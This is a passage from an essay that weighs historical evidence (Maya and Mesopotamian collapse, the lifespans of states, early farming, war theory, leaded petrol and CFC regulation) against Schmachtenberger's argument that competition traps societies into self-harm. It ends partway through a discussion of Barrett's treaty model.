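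These droughts came too late and too far north to explain how the southern breakdown began. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, a 2023 study using evidence from a cave in Belize, finds severe drought there between 700 and 800, when political institutions were starting to fail and the population was starting to fall. The timing of the rains also became less regular from year to year. A farmer who plants at the first rain can lose the seed if the next rain is weeks late, even in a year with enough rain overall. The study describes the importance of climate to the Maya decline as still debated, and proposes that drought and erratic rain contributed to a gradual process that also had other causes.

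War was one of those causes, and it could start without a drought. David Wahl and colleagues (2019) found a thick layer of charcoal from the 690s in mud from a lake beside the city of Witzna in Guatemala. An inscription at the rival city of Naranjo records that its forces burned Witzna in 697. Activity around the lake fell sharply afterwards. Maya kingdoms were still flourishing then, so the destruction of whole cities cannot have been only a desperate response to the later droughts.

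The evidence on deforestation is mixed. Bare ground returns less moisture to the air than forest does, so clearing trees can reduce rainfall. Benjamin Cook and colleagues (2012) used a climate model to estimate that clearance could account for up to about 60% of the drying at the time. If so, the Maya partly caused the drought themselves, and each farmer who cleared a field slightly reduced the rainfall for everybody downwind. But Cameron McNeil and colleagues (2010) examined pollen from Copán, a city whose collapse is often blamed on deforestation, and found that its forests had been recovering in the centuries before its dynasty fell.

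Rivalry between kings fits Schmachtenberger's argument better than deforestation does. Dozens of kingdoms competed for captives, tribute and prestige, and a king who stopped fighting to store grain might have lost his throne to a neighbour. This is plausible, but evidence from stalagmites and pollen can't confirm it. Rivalry alone also doesn't explain why Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, grew into a great power while southern cities were emptying. A full explanation has to include differences between cities, such as trade routes, access to groundwater and forms of government, as well as the competition they had in common.

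### Salt in southern Mesopotamia

The theory about Mesopotamia is that irrigation slowly damaged the soil with salt. River water contains a little salt. When farmers irrigate flat, poorly drained land, water collects underground and rises towards the surface, where it evaporates and leaves the salt behind. Barley tolerates salt better than wheat, but eventually neither will grow.

In *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture* (1958), Thorkild Jacobsen, an expert on Sumerian texts, and the archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams argued that salt had helped to break up Sumerian civilisation in what is now southern Iraq. They used marks left by grains in pottery for the earliest period, and clay tablets recording harvests for the later ones:

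| Approximate date | Wheat as a share of the grain crop | Grain yield (litres per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 3500 BC | about half | no records |
| 2400 BC | one-sixth | 2,537 |
| 2100 BC | under 2% | 1,460 |
| 1700 BC | none | 897 |

In their explanation, the cities of Girsu and Umma fought for generations over land and water. Umma lay upstream and could interfere with Girsu's canals, so a ruler of Girsu had a canal dug from the Tigris. It eventually brought so much water to the region that fields became waterlogged and salt rose to the surface. Of the three histories, this one most closely resembles Schmachtenberger's argument, because a city damaged its own soil by protecting its water supply from a rival.

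In *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (1985), Marvin Powell disputed the evidence. He reread the tablets and questioned how Jacobsen had interpreted their terms and measures, so some of the apparent fall in yields may come from translation. The last figure in the table also comes from a different city, Larsa. Farmers can have good reasons other than salt to prefer barley, and Powell argued that Sumerians knew how to manage salty ground by washing the salt down with extra water and leaving fields fallow. In 1988 Michal Artzy and Daniel Hillel, a soil scientist, defended the older theory, arguing that irrigation without drainage in such a landscape would be expected to bring up salt, however the tablets are read.

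The two sides are partly answering different questions. Salt is certainly a hazard of irrigating southern Iraq, and farmers there still struggle with it. The evidence on whether it ruined the Sumerian cities comes from a few sets of harvest records, which specialists interpret differently. In 1974 the archaeologist McGuire Gibson suggested how both sides could be right. Fallowing controls salt because wild plants dry out the subsoil while a field rests, but governments that wanted more grain pressed farmers to skip the fallow years. On this view, the farmers' rules worked until someone with power over the farmers had a reason to break those rules, much as some of the community forests in the review by Cox and colleagues did well until timber markets arrived.

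Farming in Mesopotamia survived in any case. Power moved north to Babylon, and scribes kept writing cuneiform for about another 1,700 years. Adams's later surveys showed that irrigation reached its greatest extent under the Sasanian kings, in the centuries before the Arab conquest of the 600s.

### How long states last

Writers can pick three famous ruins to fit a theory, so it helps to look at a large sample. Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and four colleagues studied 324 states that existed between about 2000 BC and AD 1800 in a 2023 paper. They used survival analysis, which doctors use to study how the risk of death changes with age.

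The method centres on the hazard, h(t), which is the yearly risk that a state will end once it has lasted t years. The share of states still standing at age t is then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If a state's chance of falling were always 0.5% a year, states would last 200 years on average, with 37% reaching 200 years and about 14% reaching 400. A state that had stood for three centuries would be no more likely to fall in the next year than a new one. An earlier study of 42 empires found a pattern like this, with no sign that older empires were more likely to fall.

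Scheffer and his colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) reports a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China. Ageing affects people much more severely, since their risk of dying doubles every six or seven years and keeps rising. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that the team got a similar result from Seshat, a separate database of 291 historical societies.

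Some states may have been frailer than others from the start, but that can't explain why the hazard rises with age. The frail states would fall first, which would make the hazard go down, though this sorting may help explain why it stops rising. Missing records are a bigger worry. A kingdom that lasted 15 years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia than one that lasted 300, and leaving out short-lived states makes young states look safer than they were.

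Even if states do age, the curve doesn't show why. The researchers suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and conflict within the elite, among other possibilities. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the research, argues that droughts and invasions are often only triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. The history of the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest gives this some support. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each time, population and maize production fell while violence rose, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Slower recovery is a common sign that a system is losing resilience, but it can have many causes, and only some of them are the perverse incentives or races in Schmachtenberger's argument.

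### The end of a state and the end of a civilisation

Metacrisis writers sometimes make the broader claim that every past civilisation destroyed itself, so the present global one probably will too. The obvious objection is that most of what fell were governments rather than whole civilisations. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an interview with Scheffer, refers to civilisations in its headline, but the study it discusses is about states.

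*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources by force from a population in a given territory and impose rules on it. Kemp took the dates of each state's beginning and end from historians' usual chronologies, so an ending could be the ruin of a whole society, a coup, a new Chinese dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. The full dataset covers more than 440 states and leaves out city-states and "civilisations". Kemp also excluded 30 cases because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. These include the Maya and Rapa Nui, so the dataset cannot be used to confirm claims about either.

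Estimates of how long states last depend on how an ending is defined. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge offers a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. CSER also warns users not to confuse states with civilisations. The 2023 research produced an average lifespan of about 200 years, but Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives 326 years for states in general and 155 for the largest, according to Kirkus Reviews. Different lists and definitions probably account for much of the gap.

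A civilisation ends only when a region loses many of its people, its cities and its shared institutions, and does not recover them for generations. The collapse in the southern Maya lowlands comes close to that standard, although millions of people still speak Mayan languages. The fall of a Chinese dynasty does not come close, because each new dynasty inherited the old script, much of the old bureaucracy and most of the same villages.

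Disaster can also happen without any state ending. The economist Paul Seabright points out in his review *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026) that millions of people starved or were massacred in China's Taiping Rebellion in the 1800s, while the Qing dynasty survived for another half-century. A list of fallen states would therefore miss the rebellion. It would include some of the earliest collapses, in which people got tired of paying taxes and walked away.

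Kemp's book is mainly about who gains and loses when states fall. He calls states that rest on domination "Goliaths", and argues that they weaken themselves as wealth concentrates and elites fight over it. A drought or invasion that such a state might once have survived can then bring it down. Many of the people it ruled lose little when it falls, and some gain. By one calculation he cites, inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the theoretical maximum, at which one person owns everything beyond what the rest need to survive. According to a summary of his argument in The Tyee (2025), people ate better and grew taller after the empire fell.

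Skeletons do seem to show that people grew taller after the western Roman empire fell. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* reproduces a chart in which people in the western empire were shortest from about 150 BC to AD 400, and then became much taller. The historian Bret Devereaux disagrees that the fall did people good, because archaeologists also find less pottery, fewer tiled roofs and smaller settlements after it. Height is also hard to interpret. If war and disease killed many people, the survivors had more land each and could eat better, as peasants did after the Black Death. Their height would not show whether that gain was worth the deaths.

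People today would also find it harder to live without a state. A Roman farmer could keep growing wheat after the tax collectors left, but a large city today depends on electricity, distant farms and a working payment system. The mild collapses in Kemp's history are therefore weak evidence that a future one would be mild.

If Roman subjects were short and ill because their rulers took so much from them, the empire was working against their interests during its most successful centuries, and its fall removed one cause of the harm. Someone who counts only collapses as failures would miss this misalignment and record those centuries as a success.

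## Farming, early states and war

Selection can spread a way of life that makes people worse off, as long as its followers multiply faster than their neighbours or defeat them. Schmachtenberger's remaining historical evidence, which includes the adoption of farming and the long record of war, fits this pattern, as does the growth of early states.

### The health of early farmers

People in southwest Asia began farming about 12,000 years ago. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds took up farming independently, so the cause was probably not a local accident.

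In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, in which specialists compared the skeletons of foragers and early farmers region by region. Hunger or illness in childhood can interrupt the growth of tooth enamel and leave a groove, and anaemia or infection can leave pits in the skull. Most contributors found more of these grooves and pits among farmers. After people at Dickson Mounds in Illinois turned to intensive maize farming, signs of anaemia became about four times as common and signs of infection about three times as common.

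Early farmers were usually shorter too. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declines in height in 14 analyses, which together cover most of the inhabited world. Some of the exceptions are in places where people began growing wet rice.

Height depends on genes as well as food and health, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA and found that the estimates dropped sharply when farming arrived. The migrants might therefore have been short even if they were well fed.

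To separate the two causes, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They predicted each person's height by adding up the effects of genetic variants linked to height in Europeans today, then compared the prediction with the height they estimated from the person's long bones. Relative to prediction, people of the Neolithic, when farming reached Europe, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Height later recovered, and Iron Age people were 3.3 cm taller than Neolithic people by the same measure.

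When the team also adjusted for ancestry across the whole genome, the gap between foragers and Neolithic people fell to 2.8 cm. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The genetic prediction explained only about 4% of the differences in height in a 2021 preprint by Marciniak and colleagues, which covered 160 people. Genes explain about 80% in many modern populations, so the first correction leaves most of the genetic difference in place. Correcting for ancestry removes more of it, but may also remove some of the effect of farming, because foragers and farmers mostly had different ancestors.

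James Wood and colleagues raised a more general objection in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Disease takes time to mark bone, so a child who dies within days leaves a healthy-looking skeleton, while one who survives for years may leave a damaged one. Suppose a severe infection strikes 100 forager children and 100 farmer children, and 20 of the foragers and 50 of the farmers survive with marks on their bones. The farmers' adult skeletons would look sicker even though fewer of their children had died. Average age at death can also mislead, because a growing population has many children and therefore many child deaths.

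Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still forage while others have settled and begun to farm. The settled Agta were in worse health and lost more of their children, which is the opposite of what Wood's explanation requires. But they had so many more births that they still raised more children in total. A modern group is an imperfect guide to people who lived 10,000 years ago, but similar damage appears on several continents, so early farming probably did harm people's health in most of the places where they took it up.

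### Why farming spread anyway

The Agta's birth rate suggests how a less healthy way of life could spread. Suppose women in a foraging population have four children each and half survive to adulthood, so the population stays constant. Farming women have six, because a settled mother can wean earlier and does not have to carry infants between camps. Only 40% of the farmers' children survive, but that is still 2.4 per woman, so the farming population grows by a fifth each generation. If farmers start as 1% of the region's people, they make up half after about 25 generations, or roughly 700 years, even though their children remain less likely to survive than foragers' children.

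Higher productivity does not seem to explain why farming spread. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated how many calories people get from an hour of foraging and from an hour of growing cereals by hand, including the work of storing and processing the grain. He found no sign that the first farmers were more productive than foragers, and suggested that farming spread because it increased population and military strength, since a larger village could send more people to fight.

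Stored grain could also carry a family through a bad season, but only if other people didn't eat it. Most foragers share food, and nobody has much reason to plant a field if anyone may harvest it. Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued in 2013 that farming and private property therefore had to develop together. Farming depended on property but also made it practical, because a family can guard a granary or a flock far more easily than a herd of wild gazelle. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* makes a related proposal, that farming had no productivity advantage but in some places reduced conflict between what individuals wanted and what the group needed.

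A family that took up farming may have chosen sensibly. Stored grain protected it against hunger, while many of the harms fell on others, since each additional household in a crowded village made it easier for disease to spread. No family could avoid disease by farming less. Once the population had grown too large to live on wild food, many people would have starved if they had gone back to foraging.

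Farming is better evidence for the structural claim than the collapses are, because it began in many separate places and spread even though it harmed people's health. It is harder to judge how much harm it did. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. But farming also allowed many more people to live, and anyone who counts their lives as a gain may judge it differently from someone who looks only at average health.

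### The parable of the tribes

About 15,000 years ago almost everyone lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands. By 5,000 years ago, according to *The economics of early inequality*, elites in the states of Mesopotamia and Egypt controlled the land, inherited their privileges and often lived far better than commoners. It isn't obvious why most people would have agreed to this.

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, the American writer Andrew Schmookler (1984) argued that they did not have to agree. He thought history as a whole did not fit what he called the commonsense theory, in which people try new things and keep the ones they like. The theory explains better cooking and pottery well enough. But if choice had guided all of history, life should have improved steadily, whereas the great monuments of the ancient world were built by slaves whose ancestors had been free. He did not think foolish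 choices could explain this either, because people in most times and places managed their circumstances resourcefully.

His alternative is a story about several tribes living within reach of one another:

1. No authority stands above the tribes, so nothing prevents one of them from attacking another.
2. If every tribe chooses peace, all of them can have it. If one chooses conquest, the others lose that option.
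3. The aggressor destroys one neighbour and takes its land. It conquers a second and makes its people serve the conqueror. A third flees to some poor and remote place, and the aggressor occupies its old home.
4. A fourth tribe successfully defends itself, but only by adopting weapons and organisation like the aggressor's.

Each of the four outcomes leaves more of the region under what Schmookler called "the ways of power". Peaceful tribes can disappear even if they are happier and in the majority. He argued that this process, repeated over thousands of years, favours iron over copper, central command over local independence, and people willing to exploit nature over people who revere it. Fleeing gives a tribe only temporary safety, because growing populations and better transport eventually make remote places worth taking. As evidence, Schmookler (2017) pointed to the seven places where civilisation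 arose independently, all of which developed domination, slavery and war.

The parable is a multipolar trap in which the losers lose their land or their independence, not just income. It explains more than the prisoner's dilemma does about why opting out is hard. However, it leaves out a fifth possibility, that the threatened tribes form an alliance, which might let them defend themselves with ordinary weapons and without a king. Schmookler could reply that a permanent alliance needs taxes and commanders, which would make it a kind of state, but some alliances need much less of both than an empire does.

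Copying an enemy's methods is not always harmful either. An army needs healthy recruits, and a ruler who needs loyal soldiers may have to give them land or rights. Schmookler accepted that conquest often changes the conquered only slightly, and expected the greatest changes where the victor had won because of a very different culture. He also presented the parable as describing the whole course of civilisation rather than particular events, so a few counterexamples can't refute it. A fair test would have to cover many societies over a long period.

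### A test on 373 societies

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test, based on Seshat, the database also used in the research on how long states last. The sample covers 373 societies in 35 areas between 9600 BC and AD 1900. The areas come from ten world regions, each with at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between.

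The team measured three outcomes: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They considered 17 possible predictors, including irrigation, markets, class divisions, belief in punishing gods, farm yields and weapons. Their model used conditions in one century to predict the outcomes in the next, which helps to show what came first. They tried every combination of predictors, more than 100,000 in all, and penalised models for unnecessary predictors.

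Only four predictors had a consistent effect. In the table, P is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large.

| Predictor | Size | Levels of hierarchy | Specialised government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 |
| Variety of military technology | positive, not significant | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
| Farm yields | P < 0.05 | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
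| Years since farming began | P < 0.001 | P < 0.001 | positive, not significant |

The results give little support to theories that states grew because they provided useful services such as irrigation or trade. Farming alone was not enough to produce large states. In 23% of the regions where farming was common before 500 BC, no state of at least 100,000 square kilometres appeared before 1500.

The equation for size shows how large the military effect is:

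Scale(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Yield + 0.00002 × Years + 0.16 × IronCavalry

Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, and each additional point means roughly ten times as much of each. IronCavalry is 0 for societies with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for those with both. With a yield of one ton per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, Scale settles at about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and at 6.0 with them, which makes the second society nearly thirty times as large as the first.

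Herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented cavalry without having a state, which helps rule out the possibility that societies acquired more weapons because they were already large. Very large empires followed three or four centuries after cavalry reached each major part of Eurasia. Hawaii changed much faster. Several chiefdoms divided the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778, and soon after Western weapons became available, one ruler used them to conquer the rest.

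Other researchers have doubts. Big Think reports that the archaeologist William Taylor thinks the date when people first rode horses is too uncertain for this kind of analysis, and that the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder questions whether cavalry can explain empires that appeared 300 to 400 years later. The Incas built a huge empire without iron or horses. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas helped by carrying supplies, but the historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, finds this unconvincing.

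The data are another concern. The Seshat team retracted an earlier paper, on belief in moralising gods, after critics showed that it had treated missing records of the belief as evidence of its absence. For the 2022 study, the team instead filled gaps with a range of plausible values. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity in its review draw on Seshat, so independent checks are scarce. Iron and cavalry also spread across Eurasia in one connected process, so the areas there are not independent cases. Iron improved farm tools as well as weapons, so its effects may not have come through war alone.

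The test supports Schmookler's claim that military competition favoured larger and more hierarchical societies. It doesn't show that their people were worse off, because none of the three outcomes measures health, freedom or happiness. In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Turchin argues that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality, but also institutions that promote cooperation and welfare, because societies whose members worked together tended to win.

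### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

Schmookler thought the lack of a higher authority made a struggle for power inevitable. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that this lack is not enough to explain war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would gain from agreeing beforehand on the division a war would probably produce.

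Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer damage worth 0.1. A's expected gain from war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A should therefore accept any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3, so both do better than fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if A's chance of winning is p and war would do damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B, both sides prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such a deal always exists if war is damaging, both sides agree on the odds, neither enjoys gambling, and they can divide the territory.

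Fearon argued that rational states fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. One is private information. If A has a secret weapon and puts its chances of winning at 0.8, it will want at least 0.7. If B does not know about the weapon and thinks the odds are even, it will concede at most 0.6, so no split satisfies both. A could tell B about the weapon, but a weak state would make the same claim, so B has little reason to believe A. Revealing the weapon might also help B defend against it.

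The other is a commitment problem. Suppose A is growing stronger and will win with probability 0.9 next year. A offers B a permanent share of 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 B can expect from fighting now. But next year A could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.65. B knows this, so it attacks before A gets stronger. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken, and a treaty would help only if someone could enforce it.

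Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as which of two princes should take a throne. Fearon considered this a possible but less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually offer money or other concessions instead. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are commitment problems too.

These explanations treat each state as a single person. Fearon set aside wars that benefit rulers while harming soldiers and citizens, though he thought them very important in practice. In the example, if A's ruler suffers none of the harm from the fighting and expects personal gains from the war worth more than 0.1, no split would satisfy both the ruler and B any longer. An ordinary citizen of A would still prefer a deal. Such a war is a clear case of an institution working against the people it governs, and it can happen without a rivalry getting out of hand.

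Fearon's argument also changes the parable of the tribes. A weak tribe facing a strong one should offer tribute, which would save both a war. But the tribute strengthens the strong tribe, which can't credibly promise not to return for more. The parable therefore applies best where power shifts quickly and nobody can enforce agreements. Even there, it may not predict which disputes end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that predicting whether a particular crisis will lead to war is like predicting a coin toss.

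### How often wars are about resources

Schmachtenberger's evidence includes wars over resources. Carol and Melvin Ember tested a version of the idea that people fight over resources in 1992, using records of 186 mostly small-scale societies. Societies that feared sudden disasters, such as droughts or floods that destroyed food, fought much more often. Chronic shortage did not predict war well. The winners usually took land or other resources, even when they were not short of them at the time. People seem to have fought partly to protect themselves from future hunger, which makes sense if they could not trust their neighbours to help.

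How many wars between modern states were fought over resources depends on whether land counts as a resource. Kalevi Holsti examined the issues behind wars since 1648 in *Peace and War* (1991) and found that territory was among the most common. But governments want territory for defence, national pride and the people who live there, as well as for its soil and minerals.

Emily Meierding's *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) examined a century of conflicts and found that countries do not start major wars simply to seize oil. Invasion is expensive, occupied oilfields are hard to run, and other countries retaliate. Meierding argues that governments' fear for their own survival led even to Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found in 2015 that conflict between neighbouring countries since the Second World War was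 more likely when one of them had oil close to the border.

These findings are compatible. Oil near a border can make a dispute more dangerous even if it is not why either government goes to war. Whichever side controls the oil becomes richer and better armed, which creates a commitment problem. Resources are often at stake in war, but the evidence does not support the view that scarcity regularly drives states to fight.

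### Whether war has declined

A war scholar quoted in Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence* says that war clearly increased through the Neolithic and into the Bronze Age. This would fit the parable, since farmers had stores to steal and land they could not easily leave. The historian Ian Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, accepts that farming trapped the losers of wars, but is more hopeful about the result. He argues that victors absorbed the losers into larger societies, whose governments suppressed violence at home and, as a side effect, made people richer. He concludes that war reduced violence in the long run, despite doing great harm in the short run.

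Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He compared prehistoric burial sites, where on average about 15% of people had died violently, with the twentieth century, for which he put the figure at about 3%, including deaths from famines and genocides. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that the sites on Pinker's list were unusually violent. Comparing percentages can also mislead, because a village of 100 may send 25 people to fight, but a country of 100 million never sends 25 million. A smaller share of the country's people can therefore die in battle even if its government is no more peaceful.

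*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (Basava, 2025) compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that more complex ones were more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately.

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and many people attribute this at least partly to nuclear weapons. Aaron Clauset asked in 2018 whether such a long peace could be luck. He analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that a few enormous wars caused most of the deaths. When the size of wars varies this much, decades can pass without a huge one even if the risk has not changed. By his calculation, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could tell from the data that the risk had fallen. Smaller conflicts continue, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at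 least one state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946, when its records begin.

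## Leaded petrol, CFCs and carbon dioxide

Twentieth-century pollution allows a closer comparison than the spread of farming or the growth of early states, because similar companies and governments dealt with several pollutants and got very different results. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), introduced both lead in petrol and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Countries took a century to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, but they agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after two chemists published a warning. They still emit close to record amounts of carbon dioxide.

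### Leaded petrol

In early car engines, some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment. This "knocking" wasted power and damaged the engine. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped it. The historian William Kovarik (2005) shows in *Ethyl* that the laboratory already knew of other remedies, including mixing petrol with 10% to 20% alcohol, which worked just as well. But a gallon needed only a penny's worth of lead, and Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and make about $36 million a year.

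Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned GM about the additive. Charles Kraus, who had worked on it for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that GM had thought seriously about it but had no experimental data. GM still began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. That year Irénée du Pont, whose company DuPont part-owned GM and made the additive, urged his staff to hurry because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition".

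By the autumn of 1924, seven workers had died at factories in Ohio and New Jersey. Five more then died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery, after hallucinations and violent fits. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Midgley poured the additive over his hands at a press conference and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. At a government conference in May 1925, the companies maintained that nothing else would work. Kovarik found that their internal memos discussed several alternatives, and that Standard Oil was already selling a successful benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington.

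The government appointed a committee of medical experts, who had a few months to study workers at garages and filling stations. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful. They asked for research to continue, but the government did not fund any. For the next forty years most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, the company GM and Standard Oil set up to sell the additive. Kehoe argued that the body copes with lead naturally and that children show no symptoms below 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood. US health authorities now follow up any child with more than 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

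Our World in Data attributes the long delay to the lack of real evidence of harm before 1969. That evidence was lacking partly because the industry funded and controlled the research. The first serious challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in his samples while trying to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding, and he nearly lost his job because oil executives on his university's board pressed the dean to dismiss him.

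The United States began to remove lead from petrol mainly to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Carmakers planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required much cleaner exhaust. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it had more to gain from unleaded petrol than from lead. Filling stations had to stock unleaded from 1974. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead would be more than ten times the costs, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. According to Type Investigations (2000), average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 75%.

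Japan moved faster. In 1970, Japanese newspapers reported high lead levels in people living near a busy Tokyo junction. Unleaded petrol went on sale in 1972, and in 1986 Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely.

In 2002, 117 countries still allowed leaded petrol, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Some had old refineries that would have needed expensive upgrades, and the remaining makers of the lead additive wanted to keep their customers. One of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. UNEP helped governments test people's blood, upgrade refineries and plan the change. Luc Gnacadja, then environment minister of Benin, told National Geographic that he was convinced after one briefing, at which he learned that leaded petrol was costing his country 1.2% of its GDP in lost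 earnings. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, although some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

UNEP estimates that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, or 2.6 each on average. The Consilience Project, which uses Midgley's additive as its first example of naive progress, cites a study that attributes 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019 to lead. But that figure covers lead from every source, including batteries, paint and cookware, so petrol accounts for only part of it.

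Leaded petrol lasted a century even though no country needed a treaty to ban it. Most of the lead from a car's exhaust settles near the road, so a country that banned leaded petrol kept most of the benefit whatever its neighbours did. A prisoner's dilemma between countries therefore can't explain the delay. Within each country, a few companies made large profits while millions of people each suffered a small harm that no doctor could detect in any one of them.

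### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous or flammable. In 1928 Midgley's team found that a CFC, a compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, was neither. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foam and solvents as well.

CFCs are so stable that they don't break down in the lower atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to them higher up. After drifting up for years, they reach the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

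Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen. It then gives up that atom in a second reaction and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so Molina and Rowland's theory implied more skin cancer and crop damage.

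Americans bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used CFCs. Other uses of CFCs kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a loss that no model had predicted. The following year DuPont endorsed international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

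Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which industrial countries had to finish by 1996.

### Barrett's analysis of the treaty

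The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), asked why this treaty worked when most environmental treaties achieve little. He started from the EPA's estimates of what the treaty would mean for the United States up to the year 2165, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties cut CFCs | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

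Most of the benefit came from avoiding deaths from skin cancer. Estimates so far into the future are bound to be rough, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the costs. Cutting CFCs was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States.

Other countries had less to gain. People with darker skin are less prone to skin cancer, and families in India and China wanted refrigerators. A simple model shows how the treaty changed the choice for such countries. Suppose there are 100 countries, and a cut by any one of them gives a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included, at a cost of c to the country that makes it. A country paid s for joining, and facing a trade loss of t for each member if it stays out, gains the following by joining k others:

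1 − c + s + tk

If c is 3.5 and the treaty has no payments or trade restrictions, a country loses a net 2.5 by joining, however many others have joined. If the treaty adds trade restrictions with t at 0.1, a country gains by joining once more than 25 others have joined. Adding a payment of 1.5 lowers that threshold to 10. If a cheaper substitute also reduces c to 2.5, a country gains by joining once one other country has joined.

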